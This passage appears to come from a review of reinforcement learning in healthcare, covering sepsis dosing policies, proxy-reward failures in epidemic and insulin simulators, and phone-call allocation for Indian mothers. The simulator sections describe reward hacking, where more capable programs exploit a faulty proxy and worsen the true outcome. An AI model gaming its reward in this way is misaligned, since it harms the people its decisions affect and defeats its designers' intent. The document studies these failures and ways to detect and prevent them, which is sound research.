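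Jeter and colleagues raised this problem with the AI Clinician and reported that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the comparison was unfair because the estimate for no drugs used only the healthiest patients. They said the same bias could not explain their own policy's score, since that policy recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

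The reply shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold treatment, but not that the estimate of 84.5 was sound. Gottesman and colleagues describe how to check such figures by converting them into death rates. If records last about fourteen steps, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the actual 16.4% in the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%, and better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to prevent nine in ten of these deaths.

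Komorowski and colleagues also reported, as evidence for their program, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when they graphed this comparison for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so large departures from almost any policy are associated with more deaths. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) nevertheless uses this comparison to suggest that its policy could improve survival.

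Gottesman and colleagues recommend keeping learned policies close to what doctors already do, reporting how many patients the estimate actually depends on, and asking clinicians to review every stage, including the reward. Several of them helped write guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the AI Clinician's creators cited those guidelines and said their system was far from ready to recommend doses for patients.

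### A good score on a questionable reward

Even a perfect off-policy estimate would measure only how much reward a policy receives. If the reward in the fluid example were given for each hour of normal blood pressure instead of for survival, the weights would be the same, and a high estimate would mean more hours of normal blood pressure, whether or not that is what the doctors want. In a simulator, researchers can run a policy and score it against a second objective, but they can't run a new policy on patients whose care has already been recorded.

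The most prominent recent study is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA* in 2025. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues asked when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Each hour, their program chose whether to start vasopressin or wait. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

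The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37). Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The reward combined several goals. Hrishee Vaidya lists the points in *OVISS*, a May 2025 appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website about intensive care research.

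| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour of survival | +1 |
| Lower lactate (a sign of poor circulation) over six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure restored to 65 mmHg over four hours | +1 |
| Less organ failure over six hours | +3 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose over four hours | +1 |

Vaidya points out that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets the same score as one who dies after 44 hours, because 44 − 20 = 24. (This ignores the smaller rewards and the discount for later hours.) No doctor would consider those outcomes equal. In *ABC'S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) add that small rewards can accumulate over many hours until they outweigh the penalty for death, and that the researchers had not calibrated the weights against evidence.

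The reward may also encourage vasopressin use for reasons unrelated to survival. The OVISS reward gives points for a lower norepinephrine dose and for restored blood pressure. Murray and colleagues note that in randomised trials, drugs of vasopressin's type reduced the need for others such as norepinephrine, but the evidence that they prevent deaths is weak (relative risk 0.95, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). A program maximising the reward could therefore recommend vasopressin widely even if the drug prevented no deaths.

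Patients whose treatment matched the rule died less often, which is separate evidence because this comparison does not use the reward. But the comparison relies on the records containing the main reasons for doctors' choices, and they did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. By the study's calculation, an unrecorded factor linked to both treatment and death could explain the whole result if its association with each had a risk ratio of about 1.46.

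### Changing the weights

Kalimouttou and colleagues also tried a version of the reward with equal weights. According to Vaidya, the program then failed to find a policy that scored better than the doctors. How much this matters depends on which weights changed, and the two accounts differ. Vaidya describes equal weights for everything except death, which would be a small adjustment. The *JAMA* paper describes equal weights for every component, which would also have made death count for much less. Either way, the main result depends on weights that nobody had derived from patients' or doctors' preferences.

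*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a September 2026 review by Zhao, argues that researchers should make this kind of test a primary analysis instead of a minor check. The weights express judgements about how bad one outcome is compared with another, and patient data cannot supply those judgements. Zhao writes that if a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with the specification rather than a winning policy.

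Suppose that, compared with waiting, starting a drug early earns an average of 5 extra points for better blood pressure and lower doses, but raises the death rate by 10 percentage points. If the penalty for a death is 20 points, the extra deaths lower the average score by 2 points, so early treatment scores higher. If the penalty is 100, they lower it by 10 points, so waiting scores higher. The recommendation changes when the penalty passes 50. If a report gave this threshold as well as the higher-scoring policy, doctors could see that the recommendation depends on the penalty and decide which side of 50 they were on.

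Murray and colleagues suggest that, for OVISS, the smaller rewards should never be able to add up to more than the penalty for death. Zhao suggests that when people disagree about a trade-off, researchers should report the outcomes separately instead of adding them into one score.

### Limits that an optimiser cannot trade away

Doctors want a program to follow some rules without weighing them against anything else. Designers often write these rules as large penalties, but Zhao argues that a penalty alone is not enough, because a larger reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

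A hospital might want its treatment program never to recommend large volumes of fluid for patients whose lungs are already filling with fluid. If the designers subtract 50 points for each such recommendation and score survival at +100 and death at −100, a rise of 30 percentage points in estimated survival is worth 60 points. The program will therefore recommend the fluid whenever it predicts a gain that large, even if the prediction rests on a handful of unusual patients.

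A penalty above 200 would prevent this trade, because survival can add at most 200 points. But many rules concern situations that an action only might cause. If a dose has a 5% chance of causing a dangerous state with a penalty of 200, the expected penalty is only 10 points, and an estimated gain in survival of more than 5 percentage points outweighs it. A much larger penalty could make the program avoid useful treatments that carry even a slight risk of causing that state.

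A hard limit removes the forbidden action from the list before the optimisation starts:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\in A_{\text{allowed}}(s)}Q(s,a).$$

The program cannot choose an action outside $A_{\text{allowed}}(s)$, however large its estimated benefit. This works for actions that doctors can name in advance. For dangers that arise only with some probability, Zhao notes that a cap on the average number of violations may be too weak if even one violation would be severe, so clinicians may need authority to stop the program.

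The AI Clinician was already limited to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often in the same state. This limit still allowed some unusual advice; in 237 of the 750 states, 5% of patients or fewer had received the recommended treatment. A common treatment can also be bad for a particular patient. According to Vaidya, OVISS lacked even this limit, and its method could select actions that doctors had never taken in a given situation, without any penalty.

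Newer algorithms discourage choices that the data do not support. Zhao accepts that these algorithms reduce guesswork about rare actions but points out that they cannot correct for missing information about why doctors chose a treatment. In the fluid example, both treatments were common, so a cautious algorithm would have made the same mistake.

### Doctors who saw the recommendations

Clinicians can also inspect a policy directly. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the AI Clinician Explorer, an interface that displays patients' histories alongside the program's recommendations. Some of the same researchers later ran a larger experiment with a different model, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). This model finds the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment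 with the lowest death rate among them. It does not use reinforcement learning to choose treatments, but the researchers evaluated it in the same way, with importance weighting and a reward that combined survival with changes in organ failure.

On the records of 6,928 patients, the system scored significantly higher than the doctors who had treated them. In complex cases, where the plausible treatments differed widely, the system's estimated score was slightly lower than the doctors', although the difference was uncertain.

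The researchers then gave each of 228 US critical care physicians four to six complex cases based on real patients. Five experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the system's advice. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment with the experts' top rating for that case.

| Advice shown | Chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
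| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A policy that scored well overall on past records therefore gave advice that experts often rejected in difficult cases. Expert ratings can show a disagreement that an estimate of average reward does not, and the experts do not have to put a number on every outcome. The ratings do not prove that the advice was wrong, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared under each treatment.

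Physicians who saw a single recommendation often improved on it. When the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring plan, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the vasopressor. The single-recommendation group did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid, but its advantage over physicians without advice was not statistically significant (P = 0.077).

Warnings also carried a risk: when the system wrongly advised against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. A hospital that displays exclusions as warnings should therefore have clinicians check them as carefully as the recommendations.

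### Testing earlier treatment on patients

The evidence for these policies still comes mostly from old records and written cases. Zhao describes the steps that should follow, including running a system silently alongside normal care, letting it advise clinicians in a limited way, and then comparing patients' outcomes in a controlled study.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that addresses part of the question OVISS raised. It compares hospitals that start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with hospitals that wait until 0.4. Doctors can depart from the assigned threshold when a patient needs something different. The trial can show whether earlier vasopressin helps on average, but testing whether the learned rule chooses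 the right patients would take another trial in which only some doctors receive its advice.

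## Simulated epidemics and insulin dosing: measuring when a proxy reward fails

In a simulator, unlike in a hospital, researchers can run any policy they like. They can also write two reward functions, a proxy and a "true" reward that represents the intended outcome, then train a program on the proxy and score it on the true reward. This lets them measure how much damage the proxy does.

In 2022 Pan and colleagues studied nine faulty rewards in four simulators. Two of the simulators involve decisions about people, one about restrictions during an epidemic and the other about insulin doses. Researchers have since used both to test ways of preventing or detecting the failures that Pan and colleagues found.

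### What the programs control

The epidemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 through a population, using data from Austin, Texas. Each day the program sees test results, though not the real number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current level of restrictions. The levels run from 0 to 4. The true reward balances health, the economy and politics. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, write it out as

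$$R_t=-10\,C_t-10\,P_t-0.1\left(\frac{s_t}{4}\right)^{1.5}-0.02\,|s_t-s_{t-1}|.$$

Here $C_t$ is the share of the population that is critically ill on day t, $s_t$ is the level of restrictions, and $P_t$ is the political penalty for tightening them too early. $P_t$ is zero unless the program has just raised the level while less than 0.5% of the population is infected, critically ill or dead, and it rises to 1 as that share falls to zero. The last term discourages frequent changes to the level.

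Pan and colleagues trained programs on two faulty versions of this reward. One left out the political cost, and the other kept every goal but gave too little weight to health.

The insulin simulator models a person with type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a glucose monitor. Every five minutes, the program receives the last four hours of readings and doses and sets the next insulin dose. One reward measures the health risk of the patient's blood sugar. The other measures monetary cost, at \$0.32 for a unit of insulin and \$1,350 for an emergency visit caused by low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, reasoning that a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest.

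### More capable programs, worse outcomes

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes to vary how well a program could optimise. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

When the proxy left out political cost, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward dropped sharply past a certain size, a pattern that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The larger networks had learned to tighten restrictions early, before there was much sign of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it scored well on a proxy that ignored the political cost of acting early.

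Giving health too little weight did no such damage, apparently because it hardly changed which policy came out best.

In the insulin simulator, the true reward also fell, but gradually. Larger networks reduced the health risk by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Overall, five of the nine faulty rewards lowered the true reward, four of them suddenly.

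When the researchers gave the program that ignored political cost better information, by testing more of the simulated population at random, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

A health department that tried out this proxy on a small network would have seen reasonable behaviour and no sign of the problem with the larger one. Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have revealed the problem either, because the correlation was positive in most of the simulations, even under policies that had already gone wrong.

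### Why a good correlation breaks

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of failure around this observation. They start from a reference policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A proxy $\tilde R$ is correlated with the true reward R if

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\tilde R]}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]}{\sigma_R}\right]>0,$$

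where the averages and the standard deviations σ cover the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. "Reward hacking" occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. A disappointing policy therefore doesn't count as hacking unless people would have been better off without it.

The correlation gives most weight to situations that are common under the reference policy. An optimiser can reach situations that the reference policy hardly ever does, and there the two rewards may differ by any amount.

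In an invented epidemic, each day is one of three kinds. The proxy reward leaves out political effects, including a penalty of 32 for suddenly tightening restrictions while infections are low.

| Kind of day | Share under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals under strain | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Few infections, no new restrictions | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Few infections, sudden new restrictions | 1% | 12 | −20 |

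Under the reference policy, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.82, which would reassure most planners. A program that can choose any mix of days maximises the proxy by choosing sudden restrictions every day. The average proxy reward then rises from 5.1 to 12, while the average true reward falls from 4.8 to −20. On days with few infections, a higher proxy reward always meant a lower true one, but the reference policy used sudden restrictions so rarely that the overall correlation stayed high.

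### A penalty for leaving ordinary practice

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to charge the program for spending time where the reference policy rarely goes:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

J is the average reward, and μ(s, a) is the share of time a policy spends taking action a in situation s. The distance between the two policies is

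$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1.$$

A weaker correlation makes λ larger, so the program has to stay closer to the reference policy. In the invented epidemic, λ is about 2.8. Choosing sudden restrictions every day makes χ² equal to 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, so the penalty is about 28 and the score falls from 12 to −16. The best policy under the penalty has sudden restrictions on about 3% of days and few infections without new restrictions on the rest. Its average true reward is 9.2, nearly twice the reference policy's.

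Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy's penalised score is higher than the reference policy's, its true reward is higher too. The proof requires the right value of ρ and a policy that enters only situations the reference policy also reaches.

Penalising unusual actions instead of unusual situations made little or no improvement on the reference policy in either simulator. A program can give slightly less insulin than usual at each step, so that no single dose looks odd, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

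For the insulin experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the roles of Pan and colleagues' rewards, making health risk the true reward and money the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best version and strength of the χ² penalty for each simulator. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −12.26 | −72.6 |
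| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −10.68 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without the penalty, the money-saving insulin program scored about eight times worse than the reference policy. The cost formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give for this simulator assigns no cost to high blood sugar unless the patient dies, so cutting insulin appears only to save money.

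The penalty prevented the collapse in both simulators, but it helped much more with insulin dosing than with the epidemic. Training on the true reward shows roughly how much improvement is possible. The penalised insulin program achieved 86% of that improvement, and the penalised epidemic program achieved 16%. One likely reason is that the best epidemic policies are very different from anything governments did, so the penalty discourages them along with the harmful ones.

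These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do that, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The choice matters a lot. In the insulin simulator, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one and a penalty five times as strong both gave worse results than the reference policy.

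Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the program to do well under the worst true reward that still has an assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' and did about as well on the actual true reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known goals and reports the weights under which the policy does worst. A planner could use those weights to see where the proxy is vulnerable. But this version did less well when the researchers scored it on goals missing from its list. A missing goal also caused the failure in the simulated epidemic.

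### Keeping what was wrong with past practice

A reference policy keeps the faults of whatever it imitates. Laidlaw and colleagues' epidemic policy imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used during the pandemic, and their insulin policy imitates a standard controller.

The penalty depends on how rare a situation was, so it discourages good new behaviour as much as bad. If sudden restrictions in the invented epidemic did no political harm, the best policy would be to choose them every day, but with the same λ the program would still choose them on only 3% of days. Likewise, if a hospital had always undertreated one group of patients, a program would incur a penalty for treating them properly.

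Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the reference policy only as a comparison. They train a program on the proxy, then ask whether a history (the full record of one run) from the program is better or worse than one from the reference policy. They use the answers to learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrated, then repeat the process with the corrected reward.

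In the epidemic and insulin simulators, the method produced better policies than penalising distance from the reference policy. It matched or beat the other methods even when the reference policy was an untrained network. However, the answers came from the true reward formula with some random errors added, not from people. In the insulin simulator, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

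### Checking a policy against a trusted one

A health department never sees the true reward, so it needs some other warning that a policy has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues tested whether comparison with a trusted policy could provide one. For the epidemic simulator, the trusted policy was a small network that had behaved acceptably. They compared it with each of 13 other policies. One of the researchers had labelled six of these problematic and seven acceptable, based on their true reward. At each step, they measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situation, then combined these differences into a single score for the run.

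A useful score should be higher for problematic policies than for acceptable ones. There are 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so guessing would rank about 21 correctly. The average difference over the run ranked 19 or 25 correctly, depending on how the researchers measured difference. The range, which is the largest difference minus the smallest, ranked 37 correctly. The problematic policies may have acted normally on most days and very differently on a few, which an average would hide.

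On one of the traffic tasks, the range ranked only 57% of pairs correctly. A department could not be sure in advance which score to rely on. A high score also shows only that a policy is unusual, so someone still has to work out whether the unusual behaviour is a mistake or an improvement.

### Scoring a reward against an expert's ranking

Experts can also check a reward before anyone trains a program on it. In the method that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose, an expert ranks some example histories, and the designers see whether the reward puts them in the same order. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures the agreement:

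$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

P is the number of pairs whose order is the same in the expert's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number whose order is opposite. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The coefficient, which can be calculated without writing down the true reward, is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

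Three histories from the invented epidemic each consist of a single kind of day. An expert who cares about politics ranks few infections without new restrictions first, strained hospitals second and sudden restrictions last. The proxy ranks sudden restrictions first and strained hospitals last. The two rankings agree on only one of the three pairs, placing few infections above strained hospitals, so the coefficient is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. If the expert had ranked only that pair, the coefficient would have been 1.

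The check can therefore find a fault only if the histories include the behaviour that exposes it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing histories that differ clearly, for instance by taking them from programs partly trained on different rewards. In a small test problem, scores based on 12 histories closely tracked those based on 1,200.

A reward can have a serious fault even when its coefficient is fairly high. In the paper's example, a reward gives a self-driving car 10 points for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A journey with a 10% chance of a crash then averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A sensible person would reverse only this one of the six pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67.

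Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps engineers who write rewards. In the first, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose one reward from each pair for a program that looks for food and water on a small grid. The practitioners chose the reward that led to better behaviour 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Programs trained on the resulting rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the trajectory alignment coefficient, and 20% otherwise. These averages are imprecise because each group had only five or six people. The work was also slow, as practitioners adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times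 without it.

Neither study involved an outside expert. In the first, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task's own performance measure. In the second, one of the study's researchers judged the video clips.

### Writing a reward without running a policy

Experts need histories to rank, but no one can let a real epidemic run out of control to produce one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) propose using imaginary histories instead. First, two language models hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, and draw up a short list of measurable goals with a plausible range for each. For an epidemic, the list might include critical cases and the severity of restrictions.

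The method then invents histories by picking a random total for each goal, and a respondent chooses the better of two. One might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more critical cases under lighter rules. The two histories differ in at most two goals, to keep the comparison manageable. The respondent's choices determine the weight on each goal.

The researchers tested the method by measuring how well each resulting reward agreed with a known true reward, using the trajectory alignment coefficient on 500 simulated histories. When the answers came from the true reward with some random errors, the coefficient was 0.73 for the epidemic reward with political cost and 0.94 for the one without it. For insulin, it was 0.74 for the health reward and 0.71 for the cost reward.

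They then had a language model give the answers from a plain-English description of the aims. With a realistic description of the insulin health reward, the method scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote a reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. The epidemic reward with political cost was harder. Even a description more detailed than most people would write led to a coefficient of only 0.32, compared with 0.73 when the answers came from the formula itself, so the language model probably misjudged the trade-offs in the description.

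No human expert answered any of the questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill note that people may find it hard to judge imaginary histories, some of which could never happen.

### Whose reward is the true one?

All of these results depend on a "true" reward that researchers wrote. In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues counted a program as failing when it kept the patient safer but spent more money, and Laidlaw and colleagues when it saved money but left the patient in worse health. Which of them was right depends on what the patient and the doctor want, so running the simulator for longer would not settle it.

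The true reward for the epidemic is just as debatable. Under its weights, raising restrictions by one level when nobody is infected loses 10 points for political cost. Keeping the strictest restrictions for 100 days also loses 10 points, as does having 1% of the population critically ill for 100 days. An epidemiologist who believes in acting early might reject those weights and prefer the larger networks' policy, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. For that epidemiologist, the proxy that omits political cost would be closer to the intended outcome than the "true" reward.

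## Maternal-health calls in India: does more listening mean better health?

No experiment could settle the dispute over the epidemic reward, because the researchers had invented both the true reward and the proxy. In India, a charity and a group of researchers tested a proxy on real people. Their software chooses which women should get a phone call from a health worker, and its objective is to keep as many women as possible listening to recorded health messages. The charity and researchers then ran randomised trials to find out whether the women also took better care of their health.

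The charity ARMMAN runs a programme called mMitra for pregnant women and new mothers in poor communities in the state of Maharashtra. Every week it phones them with a one- to two-minute recorded message suited to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment*, a review of the five-year project, that about 90% of the women live below the international poverty line and about 22% drop out within three months.

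A live call from a health worker can get a woman listening to the messages again. The worker explains what the messages are for and fixes practical problems, such as a wrong delivery date or messages that arrive at a bad time of day. But there are too few workers to call everyone. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20,000 women join each month and that workers make 1,000 live calls a week.

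ARMMAN wants informed women to adopt better health behaviours, recognise danger signs and seek care in time, so that fewer mothers and children fall ill or die. The software's objective covers only listening, but a call can contribute to ARMMAN's aim only if it leads to more listening, the listening changes what a woman does, and the change improves her health or her baby's.

### A model of each mother

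The software treats each woman as a small Markov process, which is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state and the action taken. She is "engaged" in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaged" otherwise. A call changes her chance of being engaged the following week. The reward is 1 for each engaged woman each week and 0 for the others, so the objective is

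$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i,t}\right]\qquad\text{subject to }\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{i,t}\le K\text{ in every week } t.$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if woman i is engaged in week t, $a_{i,t}$ is 1 if a health worker calls her, K is the number of calls the staff can make, and γ is a discount that makes later weeks count slightly less.

Mathematicians call this a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing which arms to pull on a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). "Restless" means that the arms change state even when nobody pulls them.

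Finding the best policy exactly is impractical, since even 20 women have more than a million possible combinations of states. The usual shortcut, which Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, is to score each woman separately. The score, called the Whittle index, is based on a hypothetical subsidy that the planner receives for each week a woman isn't called. Her index is the smallest subsidy at which calling her and not calling her are equally good for the planner. Each week, the software selects the K women with the highest index.

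Let $q_s$ be the chance that a woman in state s is engaged next week without a call, and $c_s$ the chance with one. The index is then

$$W(s)=\gamma\,(c_s-q_s)\,D,$$

where D is how much more future reward the planner expects from a woman who is engaged than from one who is not. If calls have no effect on women who are already engaged, then for a woman who is not engaged (state N, as against E)

$$D=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(q_E-q_N)}.$$

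Here are two invented mothers, neither of whom is engaged at the moment.

| Chance of being engaged next week | Mother A | Mother B |
|---|---|---|
| Not engaged now, no call | 10% | 10% |
| Not engaged now, call | 60% | 40% |
| Engaged now, with or without a call | 30% | 90% |

With γ = 0.9, D is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 1.22 for Mother A and 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57 for Mother B. Their indices are 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.55 and 0.9 × 0.3 × 3.57 = 0.96, so Mother B gets the call. In this example, the index is the discounted number of extra engaged weeks that one call produces. Mother A is more likely to respond, but she will probably stop listening again soon, whereas Mother B will probably continue for months.

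B is the right choice if every week of listening is worth the same. But suppose A has no other source of advice, while B's sister is a nurse. If a week of listening improves A's health more than about 1.8 times as much as B's, A should get the call, even though the probabilities in the table are correct.

### Learning the probabilities

The software predicts a new woman's probabilities from registration details such as age, education, income and stage of pregnancy. The first deployed version sorted women into 20 groups with similar listening patterns. Its predictions were rough, with a mean absolute error of 0.40 for the probabilities without a call.

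A later version used decision-focused learning. The researchers used off-policy evaluation on past records to train the model to produce the ranking with the highest estimated listening, rather than to predict the probabilities accurately. A model can be wrong about many women and still rank the right ones at the top. This method makes the software better at maximising the reward, but it assumes that listening is the right thing to reward.

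### SAHELI's effect on listening

The deployed system is called SAHELI, a Hindi word for a female friend. It went into use in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in summer 2025. The researchers measured the effect of SAHELI and earlier versions by "engagement drops". This measure takes how far the number of engaged women is below its starting level each week and adds up the weekly figures.

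| Study | Who received calls | Drops prevented, compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 trial, 23,003 women | Women in rotation | 5.2% (p = 0.740) |
| | Women with the highest Whittle index | 32.0% (p = 0.044) |
| Later trial, 9,000 women | Highest index, model trained for accuracy | 181 of 1,765 |
| | Highest index, decision-focused model | 560 of 1,765 |
| SAHELI in use, 2022 | Women selected by SAHELI | 30.5% |

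Calling women in rotation achieved little, so it matters which women are called. But the effects are smaller than the percentages make them sound. In the 2022 comparison, 5,000 women with access to SAHELI's calls listened for a total of 60,000 seconds more over three months than a similar group without access. That averages 12 seconds per woman, although only some of the women received a call.

These trials are awkward to analyse because standard tests assume that one woman's result does not depend on another's, but whether a woman gets a call depends on everyone else's index. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues avoid this problem in *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities* by running the software on the control group too, without making any calls. They then compare the women it selected in the treatment group with those it would have selected in the control group.

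They applied this method to the trial of 9,000 women. For the decision-focused model, the average effect over all 1,800 women selected was close to the threshold of statistical significance, but it was clearly positive for women selected in the first five weeks or earlier. This is good evidence that the calls increase listening for at least some women.

### What the charity's staff added

ARMMAN's staff knew much that the listening data did not show, and much of it became rules in the system. They defined "engaged". They also pointed out that some women never listen because the number is wrong or the person who answers is not pregnant, so SAHELI left out anyone who had not listened to a message for six weeks. This saves calls, but a woman who has lost access to a shared phone would look the same in the data.

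The best-documented rule limits repeat calls. At first, the software could select a woman again after three weeks. In pilot tests, a first call led 30% of unengaged women to engage, but a repeat call three weeks later led only 20% to engage. The researchers and the charity extended the wait to twelve weeks, and by early 2024 each woman could receive only one call.

The one-call rule reflects both the fact that repeat calls work less well and a judgement about how much it matters to leave a woman alone when she has shown no interest. The researchers describe leaving her alone as part of a "respectful" strategy. A model with enough data could learn the fact, but it could not learn the judgement from listening records. As with the hard limits on sepsis treatments, no predicted gain can outweigh the rule.

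ARMMAN also wanted to prioritise women with less education and income for calls, but the reward did not include this preference. The researchers checked afterwards and found that the ranking happened to favour these women anyway. Women with no formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those selected. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those selected. Nothing in the objective would prevent a retrained model from selecting different women. Researchers have since built ways for health workers to change the reward themselves.

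### Do the messages change behaviour?

More listening can improve health only if the messages work. *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Mumbai in which 1,516 pregnant women were assigned to receive the messages and 500 to receive none. After the birth, the researchers compared the two groups on 22 health practices. The message group did better on four: having a tetanus injection, consulting a doctor about bleeding, saving money for the delivery and giving birth in hospital. It did worse on two, resting during pregnancy and having a skilled attendant at a home birth.

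Before making these comparisons, the researchers left out 229 women in the message group who said they had never received a message, so the groups they compared were not exactly the ones they had assigned.

The trial's main outcome was anaemia, a common danger in pregnancy in India. The researchers planned to take haemoglobin levels from the health cards that clinics issue to pregnant women. Mechael, Kaonga and colleagues (2019), in *The Elusive Path Toward Measuring Health Outcomes*, report that only 34% of the cards in the message group and 24% in the control group had a haemoglobin entry, too few to assess anaemia. ARMMAN's summary of a companion trial on infant care reports better care practices and a positive trend in birth weight.

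These trials suggest that the messages help with some practices, compared with no messages. A health worker's call leads women who already get the messages to listen a little more, and this extra listening may do less good than the first few months of messages did.

### A trial that raised listening only

In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether the calls affected health behaviour. Their trial covered 60,464 women who had joined mMitra in the second half of 2022. The calls increased listening by 7.43 seconds per message over the next twelve messages (p < 0.001).

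Health workers later asked some of the women 20 questions about their health knowledge and practices. Those who had received a call did better on average on 15 of the questions, but the differences were small. The researchers then paired each of 218 women whose listening had risen relative to other women's after the call with a similar woman in the control group. The overall difference between these pairs was still not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

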